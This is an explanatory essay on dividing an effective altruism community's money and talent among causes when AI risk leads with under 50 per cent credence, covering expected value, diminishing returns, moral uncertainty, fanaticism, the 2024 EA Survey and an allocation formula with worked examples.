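# Dividing a community's money and talent when its top priority holds only plurality credence

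## What does it mean for a top priority to hold only plurality credence?

Cause prioritisation means comparing the world's problems to find where money and effort would do the most good. People have long set priorities within fields such as health, but the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Cause prioritization* notes that the choice between fields has had much less attention, though it may matter more. Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as they can using evidence and careful reasoning, argue openly about that choice. Many of them put AI risk first, meaning the danger that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction. Others favour work on engineered pandemics, nuclear war, or less familiar threats to the long-term future. Such a community can think AI risk is more likely than any other cause to be the best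 use of its resources, yet still give it less than a 50% chance of being the best. It then has to decide how to divide its money and people between AI risk and everything else.

In this literature, a *cause* is a problem area that can absorb money and people. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so someone with credence 0.4 in rain thinks rain somewhat less likely than not. A cause has *plurality credence* when the community gives it more credence than any rival, but less than one half. The word "plurality" comes from elections, where a candidate with 40 per cent of the vote can beat three others with 25, 20 and 15 even though most voters voted for someone else.

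The comparison with elections is useful but slightly misleading. Voters are people with interests, so a losing voter may have a claim on the winner, but a losing hypothesis is only a way the world might have been. (Whether a community should still treat its hypotheses rather like voters is disputed.) The credence that a cause is best also doesn't measure how much better or worse it is than the alternatives. If the credence that AI risk is the best cause is 0.4, the other 0.6 is credence that some other cause is better. AI risk might be a close second in all of those cases, or a waste of money in all of them, and the two possibilities call for very different budgets.

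Two arguments support spreading credence across causes. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes, argues in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (2025) that most conclusions about how causes rank rest on philosophical evidence too weak to support high certainty. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the large funder Open Philanthropy, observes in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that intelligent, reasonable people know the arguments for each position and still reject it. Neither argument gives a specific credence or identifies AI risk as the leading cause, but they make it reasonable for a community to favour one cause without giving it majority credence.

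Karnofsky's essay is also the source of the term *worldview*, meaning a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. Rethink Priorities built the idea into a model when it launched a fund in May 2026 to spread donations across causes. In that model, a worldview is a set of moral and empirical commitments together with an attitude to risk. A worldview differs from a cause because it ranks causes. Two people with different worldviews can both put AI risk first, one for the sake of the generations that extinction would prevent, the other because a catastrophe might come soon and kill people alive today. People who share a worldview can also rank causes differently. *Worldview Diversification*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), lists four worldviews, one of which covers global catastrophic risks as a whole. Two people who accept that worldview can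 still disagree about how to rank AI risk and pandemics.

### Expected value and the next unit

The standard way to choose under uncertainty is to maximise *expected value*: list the possible outcomes of each option, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and add up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can treat a patient's skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other will kill the patient, and the doctor cannot tell which is which. Put the value of a perfect cure at 100, of relief at 90 and of death at −100. Then:

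- drug A has an expected value of 90;
- drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0.

The doctor should prescribe drug A, even though it is certain not to be the best drug and B and C each have a 50% chance of being the best. The probability that an option is best can therefore be a very poor guide to whether to choose it, and this is also true of causes.

For a community with a budget, it also matters whether the expected value is that of a marginal or a total allocation. *Marginal allocation* means placing one more unit of money or labour, given everything that people have already spent. *Total allocation* means dividing the whole budget from scratch. The answers differ because causes usually show *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further unit spent on a cause does less good than the one before. Davis, in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause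 Prioritization Series*, warns that the effect of the next dollar depends on how much funding is already there, and that an average over past spending misses this. *Doing good together*, a guide to coordination from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them), where the first $10 million probably does more than the step from $100 million to $110 million.

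Suppose the ideal division of 100 units between two causes is 60 for AI risk and 40 for pandemics, and donors have so far put 50 into AI risk and 10 into pandemics. The next unit should go to pandemics, even though AI risk has the larger share in the ideal division. Someone who hears only that AI risk is the top cause will misplace that unit. It would be a worse mistake to conclude that the whole budget should move to pandemics, as someone may do after hearing only that the next unit does the most good there.

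80,000 Hours builds its advice on this difference. It contrasts a "single-player" approach, in which each donor or worker takes everybody else's behaviour as fixed and looks for the best remaining opportunity, with a "portfolio" approach, in which members ask what division would be ideal for the whole community and then move towards it. It also sketches a division for a community that agrees perfectly on the ranking of causes: perhaps 40 per cent of resources to the most effective area, 23 per cent to the next one or two, and the rest to research on priorities, neglected areas that might later rise to the top, and areas with a high probability of success. These figures are a guess and could easily move by 10 points or more, but they show that a 40 per cent share does not imply 40 per cent credence, since a community could be certain which cause is best and still give it less than half of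 its resources.

### Three quantities that can point to three causes

Someone who calls AI risk a community's top priority may mean that it has the highest credence of being the best cause, that the next unit spent on it would do the most expected good, or that more members rank it first than any other cause. People easily confuse these claims, partly because all three often favour the same cause, but they can favour different ones.

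An invented community has ten members and three causes: AI risk, pandemics and nuclear war. Four members give these causes credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, in that order, of being the best cause. Three AI enthusiasts give 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and three members who lean to pandemics give 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Each member ranks first the cause they think most likely to be best. The community's credence is the unweighted average of its members' credences, which is one of several ways to form a group's belief. A cause's *stakes* are the good that a unit of effort does in it if the view favouring that cause is right. To keep the sums short, we assume that a unit does nothing if the view is wrong.

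| Cause | Community's credence | Stakes | Expected good of the next unit | Members who rank it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 0.45 | 10 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Pandemics | 0.33 | 20 | 6.6 | 3 |
| Nuclear war | 0.22 | 15 | 3.3 | 4 |

AI risk has the highest credence, but credence doesn't measure stakes. Pandemics offer the most expected good because their stakes are double those of AI risk. Nuclear war has the most first-place rankings, but counting rankings ignores how confident each person is. Its four supporters only slightly prefer it, while those who favor AI risk are nearly sure of their choice.

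A worldview that is unlikely to be right can still have by far the highest expected value. In a footnote to the 2016 essay on Open Philanthropy's website, Karnofsky imagines a worldview that is only 20 per cent likely to be right but would, if right, lead to more than 100 times the impact of any other. If we could know this, that worldview would be the best one to act on. Some people reason this way about the far future and would bet on it even at a credence below 1 per cent. Karnofsky does not, and tends to think the plausible worldviews have roughly similar expected value.

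A cause with modest credence and huge stakes can have the highest expected value by a wide margin, so low credence in the top priority does not by itself settle whether to spread the budget. In announcing its fund, Rethink Priorities makes a common argument for spreading resources, that concentrating everything on a single cause requires extremely high confidence in one's judgements about moral weights, effects and risk. Credence alone does not support that claim. The organisation's further point, that returns diminish as money flows in, is a stronger reason to spread resources. Low credence in the top priority is still a reason to look hard at stakes and returns.

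### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about values

All the arithmetic so far assumes that one scale measures the good done in every cause. Whether such a scale exists depends on what the community is uncertain about.

Uncertainty can be purely empirical, or it can be moral. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) begins with an empirical case, in which a person deciding whether to pack waterproofs does not know if it will rain. An introductory essay, *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, contrasts the empirical question of how likely a nuclear war would be to cause human extinction with the moral question of whether the wellbeing of future generations matters morally. AI risk raises both kinds of uncertainty. How likely an AI catastrophe is, and how much another hundred researchers would reduce the chance, are questions of fact,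 even if they are hard to answer. But forecasting cannot settle how much people living a thousand years from now count, because that is a moral question.

In the empirical case, a common scale takes little work to find. The walker knows how unpleasant it is to get wet and how tiresome to carry a coat, and the weather doesn't change either judgement. A community that has settled its values also has a common scale. If it wants to save as many lives as possible, it can compare a world in which the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent with one in which it is 10 per cent, because a life saved counts the same in both. A community that is unsure of its values can't take such a scale for granted.

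Karnofsky's figures for hens and malaria show how much a comparison between causes can depend on how much hens matter. The charity evaluator GiveWell had estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy had estimated that corporate campaigns against cages spared more than 200 hens from confinement per dollar, which Karnofsky roughly converted into one year of hen life for every cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the foundation if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a human's, and no good if hens do not matter.

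Someone might have 10 per cent credence in the view that hens count equally and 90 per cent in the view that they count for nothing. One way to compare the views is to assume that a year of human life has the same value on both. The campaigns are then 1,000 times better than the malaria charity in expectation, since 10 per cent of 10,000 is 1,000. Another way, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Ted Lockhart, is to treat the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large on every view. With only these two options, the campaigns get a weight of 10 and the malaria charity a weight of 90, so the charity ranks higher. The facts and credences are the same in both cases, so the different verdicts result from how value is compared across the two views, and it is hard to say what would make one comparison correct.

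Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. Some think it can't be solved. Others think that a single universal scale applies to all moral theories, or that some pairs of theories have enough in common to establish a shared scale. A separate problem with Lockhart's rule is that it evaluates each choice in isolation, so it can recommend a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative according to every theory being considered. Coefficient Giving holds that worldviews often have no shared scale, but acknowledges that this is controversial. A common scale may therefore turn out to be possible under moral uncertainty, and it is clearly possible under empirical uncertainty, at least for someone whose values are settled.

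Disagreement among long-term causes can look purely empirical, since most people who work on them already care about the future. I would be a mistake to assume so. A nuclear war could kill billions of people and still leave survivors who rebuild. Someone who mainly counts people alive now will regard that as nearly as bad as extinction, and someone who counts every future generation equally will regard extinction as far worse. Their rankings of nuclear war against AI risk may differ even if they agree on every probability. (Karnofsky adds a further layer, methodological uncertainty, meaning doubt about how to handle doubt: how much weight, for instance, an expected-value estimate deserves when most of its inputs are close to guesses.)

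### What the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey measured

The best-known data on this community's views come from the Effective Altruism Survey. Julie Pedersen and David Moss analysed the 2024 answers on causes from about 1,850 respondents, who rated each cause on a five-point scale from no resources to "top priority". AI risks received the top rating from 35 per cent, global health and poverty from 30 per cent, animal welfare from 21 per cent, and biosecurity, which includes work against engineered pandemics, from 15 per cent. Another 47 per cent rated biosecurity a near-top priority.

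Respondents rated each cause separately and could give several of them the top rating, so the 35 per cent for AI risk is not a plurality of votes. The four figures above add up to 101 per cent, and mental health adds another 5. Ballan's digest of the results, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, describes AI risks as slightly more likely than global health to be selected as "the single top cause". That wording is loose, because the question did not ask respondents to choose only one.

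The survey also asked respondents to divide the community's resources among broad categories. On average, they gave 35.0 per cent to longtermist causes (those aimed at the long-term future, including global catastrophic risks), 36.6 per cent to near-term work for humans, 24.3 per cent to near-term work for animals and 10.0 per cent to anything else. The averages sum to more than 100 because the analysts calculated each one using only the answers available for that category. The longtermist category combines AI risk with pandemics, nuclear war and other causes, so these answers don't show how much respondents would give to AI risk alone.

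Respondents who described themselves as highly engaged with effective altruism gave 38.9 per cent to longtermist causes and 29.6 per cent to near-term human ones, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7 and 45.8 per cent. The highly engaged also rated AI risks and animal welfare higher, and the less engaged put more weight on climate change and global health. The community's view therefore depends a good deal on who is counted as part of the community, and a poll of a narrower group, such as leaders in AI safety, would measure something different.

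None of these numbers measures credence. A respondent who rates AI risks a top priority might be 90 per cent sure that it is the best cause, or only 30 per cent sure but swayed by the stakes. The preferred allocations are even further from credences, because each already reflects the respondent's view of how to divide a budget under uncertainty and diminishing returns. An average of 35 per cent is also consistent with very different distributions of answers. A few respondents gave everything to one category, and every category had some who gave it nothing. The survey is good evidence that the community is divided and that AI risk is at or near the top of its priorities, but it does not show that AI risk holds plurality credence, or what that credence would be.

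### A budget of 100 units

In an invented example, a community has 100 units to spend on four causes: AI risk, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other long-term work. Its credences that each is the best use of resources are 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. They sum to 100 because the community assumes that exactly one of the four is best. AI risk leads the next cause by 15 points, but the community still has 60 per cent credence that one of the other three is best.

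The example deliberately leaves open the stakes in each cause, how fast returns diminish, what other donors already spend, and whether the community's doubts are about facts or values. The four main approaches to dividing the budget differ in how much of this information they require.

Winner-take-all gives the whole budget to the leading cause, here AI risk. A proportional split gives each cause a share equal to the credence in it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) observe in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by something like this rule, although no earlier theory of moral uncertainty supported it. An allocation by diminishing returns moves resources between causes until the next unit would do the same expected good in any of them. A bargain between worldviews treats the rival views as parties to a negotiation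 and looks for the division they would agree on. Both Greaves and Cotton-Barratt and Kaczmarek and colleagues develop this approach.

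## When should the leading priority get everything?

The simplest way to divide the budget is winner-take-all, which gives everything to one cause. People may support it for three separate reasons. They may act on the moral theory they find most credible. They may think that, if returns never diminish, every unit of spending should go to the same cause. Or they may think the stakes under one moral theory are so high that it outweighs the rest, even if it is probably false. Only the first reason reliably favours the cause with plurality credence.

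### Acting on the most credible theory

*My favourite theory* is the rule of acting on the single moral theory one finds most credible. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of it in 2014. The rule is attractive because it needs no common scale. Someone who cannot compare a hen's welfare on one theory with a human life on another can still say which theory seems more likely and do what it recommends. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people already behave this way, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to live up to the label.

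The rule applies to the 100-unit budget only if the community's doubts are moral. A community that is sure of its values and unsure of the facts has just one moral theory, and that theory will normally tell it to weigh the probabilities. So suppose that each of the four credences belongs to a worldview, and that the worldviews rank the causes like this:

| Worldview (credence) | First | Second | Third | Last |
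|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk (40%) | AI risk | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Other work |
| Pandemics (25%) | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Other work | AI risk |
| Nuclear war (20%) | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Other work | AI risk |
| Other work (15%) | Other work | Pandemics | Nuclear war | AI risk |

The rule known as "my favourite theory" gives all 100 units to AI risk, although the community has 60 per cent credence that this is the worst of the four uses. Pandemics come first or second on every view and get nothing. The related rule of choosing the option most likely to be right also selects AI risk. A defender can't dismiss the case by saying that the worldviews have no common scale, since the table contains only rankings.

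Critics more often complain that the rule ignores stakes. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine someone with 51 per cent credence in a theory on which option A is permissible and option B is slightly wrong, and 49 per cent in a theory on which B is permissible and A is gravely wrong. The rule recommends A, which seems reckless. Gustafsson replies that "gravely" and "slightly" belong to different theories, and that nothing obvious makes them comparable. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also object that splitting a theory into variants can change which theory has the most credence.

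Gustafsson has since given up the rule because of a problem that involves no such comparison. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in each of two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise one of them to 0.6. They will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a moderate option, worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, they should choose the bold option whichever theory the argument favours. But whichever theory is true, there is a 60 per cent chance that the argument will favour it and a 40 per cent chance that it will favour the other. Always choosing the bold option therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on either theory, while always choosing the moderate option yields 4. The rule thus commits people to a plan that is worse on both theories than an available alternative.

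They could avoid this by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it, but then they would ignore moral evidence that arrives later. Gustafsson shows that several other rules that avoid comparing theories have the same problem, including one that scores each option by its place in every theory's ranking. This matters for a community that expects to keep learning about its causes. If it moves its whole budget each time a new worldview takes a narrow lead, it may do worse by every worldview's standards than if it had settled on a compromise.

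### Constant returns

A community can also reach winner-take-all by maximising expected value. It then needs a common scale for the good done in each cause, and constant returns over the whole budget, so that the hundredth unit spent on a cause does as much good as the first. If a unit does nothing when the view favouring its cause is wrong, the expected good of an allocation is

(credence × stakes × units spent), added up over the four causes.

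Moving a unit from one cause to another changes this total by the difference in their credence × stakes. With constant returns that difference never shrinks, so if it is worth moving one unit, it is worth moving all of them. When the stakes are equal, at 1 per unit, AI risk should get everything. Spending all 100 units on it has an expected value of 40, compared with 16 + 6.25 + 4 + 2.25 = 28.5 for a split in proportion to credence.

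The picture changes if a unit does twice as much good in pandemics, should the view favouring pandemics be right:

| Cause | Credence | Stakes | Expected good per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Pandemics | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Nuclear war | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Other long-term work | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |

Pandemics now lead by 0.50 to 0.40 and get the whole budget with a credence of 0.25, while AI risk has plurality credence and gets nothing. Plurality credence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for getting the whole budget.

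AI risk loses its lead if the stakes are more than 1.6 times as high in pandemics, 2 times as high in nuclear war, or about 2.7 times as high in other long-term work. These margins are small. In Karnofsky's comparison of hens and malaria, the answer to a single moral question could determine whether a charity is worthless or 10,000 times better than its rival. A community that is confident of its credences but has only a rough idea of the stakes therefore doesn't yet know which cause should come first.

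The answer also depends on what the money does when the favoured view is wrong. Suppose work on AI risk still does half a unit of good on each of the other three views. Its expected value rises to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70, and it overtakes pandemics even though their stakes are double. If the work instead does half a unit of harm on each of those views, its expected value falls to 0.10, behind all three rivals. So two communities with the same credences and stakes can have good reason to back different causes.

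### One donor and a whole community

Constant returns are a much safer assumption for a small gift than for a large budget. A thousand dollars hardly changes the value of the next dollar in a field that receives many millions a year. A donor giving that amount who wants to do the most expected good should give it all to the cause where the next dollar does the most, because splitting the gift would move some of it to a cause where it does less.

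The whole community cannot reason like this, because its spending is large enough to lower returns. Suppose the next unit is worth 0.50 in pandemics and 0.40 in AI risk, and that spending 30 units on pandemics would lower the value of the next unit there to 0.40. A donor with a hundredth of a unit should give all of it to pandemics. But if ten thousand such donors, who together hold the entire budget, act on the same figures on the same day, they will put 100 units into pandemics, about 70 more than they should.

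They can avoid this by diversifying as a group, even if each donor backs a single cause. If they give one after another and keep the figures up to date, early donors will choose pandemics and later ones will start choosing AI risk. If they must all give at once, they could agree on the ideal shares and draw lots for who funds what. A foundation that supplies a large part of a field's money is in the same position as the community, so it has to allow for the effect of its own grants.

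### The investor's reason to diversify

Many people want to spread their giving even when the sums are small, and they usually explain this by comparing themselves to investors. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor, Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give and is choosing between a charity that distributes bednets against malaria and one that treats children for parasitic worms. He thinks the bednets are slightly better in expectation, but that each charity has a 50 per cent chance of doing no net good in the long run. Giving everything to bednets maximises expected value, but splitting the money would cut the chance of achieving nothing from 50 per cent to perhaps 25.

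An investor in this position has good reason to split. Someone who is *risk averse* about money would rather have $100 for certain than an even chance of $50 or $150. Money matters more to people when they have less of it. In the extreme case, a bankrupt investor can't pay the rent and has nothing left to invest.

Nothing like this happens to an altruist whose donation fails. The tenth life saved matters as much as the first, and other donors' projects carry on as before. Even someone who is risk averse about how well the world goes as a whole has little reason to split $1,000, since the gift is a tiny part of the total and a small bet barely exposes anyone to risk on that scale. (A community that visibly wasted its whole budget might lose its supporters, which looks more like bankruptcy. But the loss of future donations is a cost that an expected-value calculation can include, without any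 appeal to risk aversion.)

For catastrophic risks, aversion to a bad total may even be a reason against spreading resources. Greaves and colleagues note that someone with this aversion might well care more about preventing catastrophes, although the effect can go either way.

The case for splitting does hold for a donor who is risk averse about the difference they make themselves. In the running example with equal stakes, putting 100 units into AI risk leaves a 60 per cent chance of achieving nothing, while an even split does 25 units of good whichever view is right. The split has an expected value of 25 rather than 40, but such a donor may accept the lower expected value to avoid the risk of making no difference.

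### Wanting to make a difference

Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better. In one of their examples, a coin toss affects how good the world will be. The numbers below measure the whole world's goodness, and 1 represents the small bonus they attach to option B.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
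| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Option A adds 10 whatever happens, while option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails. Someone sufficiently averse to making no difference will choose A. But A gives the world an even chance of 20 or 10, and B gives it an even chance of 21 or 10, so anyone who cares only about how the world turns out should prefer B. B *stochastically dominates* A, meaning it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level.

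Option B works like insurance, because it helps when things would otherwise go badly. Much work on catastrophic risk is similar. AI safety research achieves little if advanced AI would have been safe anyway, but may achieve a great deal if it would not. A donor who avoids such work because it will probably prove unnecessary is making the same mistake as someone who refuses option B.

Their other argument concerns groups. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, say the equivalent of a tenth of a life, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that if both people choose them, exactly one will succeed. Two safe projects achieve the equivalent of 3.8 lives saved, while two risky ones save four for certain. But each person will choose the safe project if sufficiently averse to having saved nobody.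 Communities of donors can do less good in the same way when every member hedges alone, because risks that deter one person may cancel out across the group.

People who dislike bets with unknown odds can face a similar problem. For example, two people bet on opposite colours, and each chooses between an urn with known proportions of red and black balls and one with unknown proportions. A win on the unknown urn saves slightly more lives. If both choose it, one of them must win, so together they are certain to save more lives than if both choose the known urn. But each may choose the known urn to avoid the ambiguity. This aversion matters for AI risk because, as Greaves and colleagues observe, experiments can't guide efforts to prevent human-made extinction in the way they guide health programmes.

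People might defend the desire to make a difference by saying that it gives their lives meaning. Greaves and colleagues accept that this explains the preference but doubt that it justifies it. It is odd to seek meaning through benevolence by following a preference that works against benevolence. The attitude need not concern one's own life, though. An onlooker might also object when a foundation moves millions from child malnutrition to the welfare of farmed insects that are probably not sentient. That makes the attitude less egoistic, but the coin-toss argument still applies because it doesn't depend on who is choosing.

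A more promising reply is to treat the community as a single agent that cares about the difference its members make together. Greaves and colleagues concede that the trap then disappears inside the group, but they ask why the boundary should fall around that group rather than everybody. A wider boundary leads back towards ordinary benevolence. Others have tried to repair the preference itself, for instance by comparing each option with all the others instead of with doing nothing. *Better difference-making views*, a forum post on such repairs, acknowledges that most versions let the ranking of two options depend on whether a third is available, and that they may favour risky bets even more strongly than plain expected value does. That would be awkward for anyone who adopted them to spread a budget.

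### When one theory sees far higher stakes

To calculate expected value, a community unsure which moral theory is right needs to measure how strongly each theory supports an option, using a common scale. The option's *expected choiceworthiness* is the average of these measurements, weighted by credence in each theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that people should maximise it whenever such a scale exists.

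Their main argument is that we should treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. Sophie is certain that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken. Moral truths, if there are any, are not matters of chance, but that makes no difference. The thousandth digit of pi isn't a matter of chance either, and someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is a 7.

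Maximising expected choiceworthiness often favours compromise. In one example, Susan must decide how to divide a drug between a human patient and a chimpanzee. She has 50 per cent credence that chimpanzee welfare matters a great deal and 50 per cent that it doesn't matter at all. Giving the whole drug to either patient risks a grave wrong. Sharing it is only slightly wrong on both views, so it is the sensible choice.

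Sharing works for Susan because it comes close to the best option on each view, but splitting a budget under constant returns doesn't come close on either. If the community gives 50 units each to AI risk and pandemics, it does half as much good as it could on each view, so the compromise can never beat both extremes. Splitting becomes attractive only when returns diminish enough that the first 50 units do much more than half the good of 100.

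With constant returns, the whole budget goes to the cause favoured by the theory with the highest product of credence and stakes, so a theory with low credence can still win if its stakes are high enough. Suppose that, on the worldview behind "other long-term work", future generations matter so much that a unit spent on its cause does ten times as much good as a unit spent on AI risk does on the AI view. Its product is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, against 0.40 for AI risk. Other long-term work therefore gets all 100 units, although the community is 85 per cent sure that some other cause is best.

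The result depends on the figure of ten, which is hard to justify. Gustafsson argues that this problem remains even if there is a universal scale of moral value. On such a scale, many versions of utilitarianism agree about every choice and differ only in how much importance they assign to everything. The usual arguments for utilitarianism don't favour any of these versions over the rest. If the community adopted a version of the long-term worldview with a tenth of the intensity, that worldview's product would fall from 1.5 to 0.15, moving it from first place to last.

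MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that people can use intuitions about cases, and can change their existing beliefs as little as possible when they come to accept a new theory. That narrows the range for someone who moves between two closely related theories, but it helps much less in comparing theories with little in common. Gustafsson is still fairly sympathetic to expected value. Even an arbitrary exchange rate between theories, if people keep it fixed, protects them from plans that are worse according to every theory.

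### Fanaticism

Acting on a credence of 15 per cent is not absurd, but the same arithmetic applies to any credence, however small. Suppose a fifth cause has one chance in a million of being worthwhile but, if both were worthwhile, would do a million times as much good per unit as work on AI risk. Its expected value is 1 per unit, against 0.40 for AI risk, so it would get the entire budget. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it as the view that, however good an outcome is, a minute chance of some vastly greater good would be better, and however bad an outcome is, a minute chance of some far greater disaster would be worse.

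In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) illustrate the case against weighted averaging with a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. One room contains a collapsed person, and the other has an even chance of containing four residents. The robot has 0.99 credence in a utilitarian theory, which scores the residents' room at −1 and the collapsed person's room at −2. It has 0.01 credence in a theory of strict duties, which scores the same rooms at −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted averages are −100.99 and −11.98, so the robot goes to the collapsed person because of a theory in which it has only 1 per cent credence. Szabo and colleagues object that letting such a theory determine the choice defeats the purpose of consulting several moral views.

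They propose ranking options by their median score instead of their average, and prove that this rule is never fanatical. It does badly when no view has a majority, however. In the running example each cause does nothing on views that together hold at least 60 per cent of the credence, so giving everything to any one cause has a median value of zero. With equal stakes the rule would put 50 units into AI risk and 50 into any one of the other three, without being able to say which. If the stakes in pandemics then doubled and the community had chosen pandemics as the partner, their share would fall to about 33 units, because less money would now be enough to match the good done by AI work. (Bargaining between worldviews avoids fanaticism in another way, by giving a view with little credence little power.)

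Infinite stakes are a worse problem. *Moral Uncertainty* describes Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 per cent sure that lying is right in this case, but has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so the average for lying is minus infinity. Doug should presumably also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, and then neither option has the better average. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord admit that they have no fully satisfactory answer. They note that ordinary empirical uncertainty raises the same problem, for example when someone is unsure whether going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven, and they expect a solution to one to work for the other.

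The case for accepting fanaticism is that the alternatives look worse. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that anyone who rejects it must turn down trades that seem obviously good. Someone could swap a sure benefit for a 99 per cent chance of one a thousand times larger, then swap that for a prize a thousand times larger again, keeping 99 per cent of the previous chance. After a thousand such trades the chance of winning anything is about one in 23,000, and further trades can make it as small as one likes. To avoid fanaticism, they have to refuse at some point, and it is hard to see why one trade should be so much worse than the one before.

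Rejecting fanaticism can also make a choice depend on events it cannot affect. Suppose extra value counts for less as the total rises, which would stop vast prizes from dominating. The total includes the past, so a donor might have to find out how well life went in ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. Russell and Zachary Goodsell have objected to this argument, and Wilkinson defends it against their objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. According to *Summary*, a forum digest of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, sceptics should prefer a middle position, on which some gambles on vast prizes are neither better nor worse than the safe option.

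A community can accept all of Wilkinson's reasoning and still have a reason to keep its money away from the fifth cause, because it can distrust the inputs. When a cause comes top only because someone has multiplied a guess of one in a million by a guess of a million, the most likely explanation is that one of the guesses is far too high. The difficulty of estimating such small credences is a weaker reason. Hardly anyone can tell a credence of one in a million from one in ten million, and at the lower credence the cause scores 0.1 and gets nothing. But a strict maximiser can give the two estimates equal weight, arrive at a score of 0.55 and still move the budget to the fifth cause.

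## How far do diminishing returns spread the budget?

The expected-value case for giving everything to one cause depends on constant returns, which few causes offer over a large budget. People tend to fund the most promising projects first, so later money goes to weaker ones. Once the next unit of money or talent in the leading cause would do less good than the first unit in the runner-up, a community that wants to do the most good should fund both.

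Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy applies this idea to global health, using the example of a funder choosing between malaria treatment in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer treatment in the United States. In 2019 malaria killed about 387,000 people under 20 in the region, while cancers and other tumours killed about 7,420 in all high-income countries. A year of preventive malaria medicine costs $5 to $6.50 per child. The funder should start with the best malaria opportunities and work down until a dollar saves as many children there as it would in cancer treatment, then fund both. Oehlsen adds that no existing philanthropic organisation is large enough to reach that point. Even with diminishing returns, a small budget can belong entirely in one cause if the gap between the causes is wide.

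### The allocation formula

Let *w* stand for a cause's credence multiplied by its stakes. With constant returns, the expected good of spending *x* units on the cause is simply *w* × *x*. To allow for diminishing returns, economists often use a curve on which the expected good is

*w* × *x*^(1 − eta) ÷ (1 − eta).

The slope of this expression is *w* × *x*^(−eta), which is the value of a little extra spending once the cause has *x* units. If eta is 0, the slope is always *w*, so returns are constant. If eta is 0.5, the community has to quadruple its spending to halve the value of the next unit. If eta is 1, doubling is enough. If eta is 2, doubling the spending cuts the value of the next unit to a quarter. The original expression would divide by zero when eta is 1, so *w* times the logarithm of *x* replaces it in that case, and the slope is still *w* ÷ *x*.

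The best division of the budget follows in a few steps:

1. If the next unit would do more good in AI risk than in pandemics, moving a little money from pandemics to AI risk raises the total. At the best division no such move can help, so the next unit must be worth the same in every cause. Call this common value *m*.
2. For each cause, then, *w* × *x*^(−eta) = *m*, and solving for spending gives *x* = (*w* ÷ *m*)^(1/eta).
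3. Since *m* is the same for every cause, spending on each must be proportional to *w*^(1/eta).
4. To use up exactly 100 units, work out *w*^(1/eta) for each of the four causes, divide each result by the sum of all four, and multiply by 100.

In the running example the credences are 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent. With equal stakes and the same eta for all four causes, the budget divides like this:

| Eta | AI risk | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Other long-term work |
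|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant returns) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.375 | 66 | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1 (logarithmic returns) | 40 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 32 | 25 | 23 | 20 |

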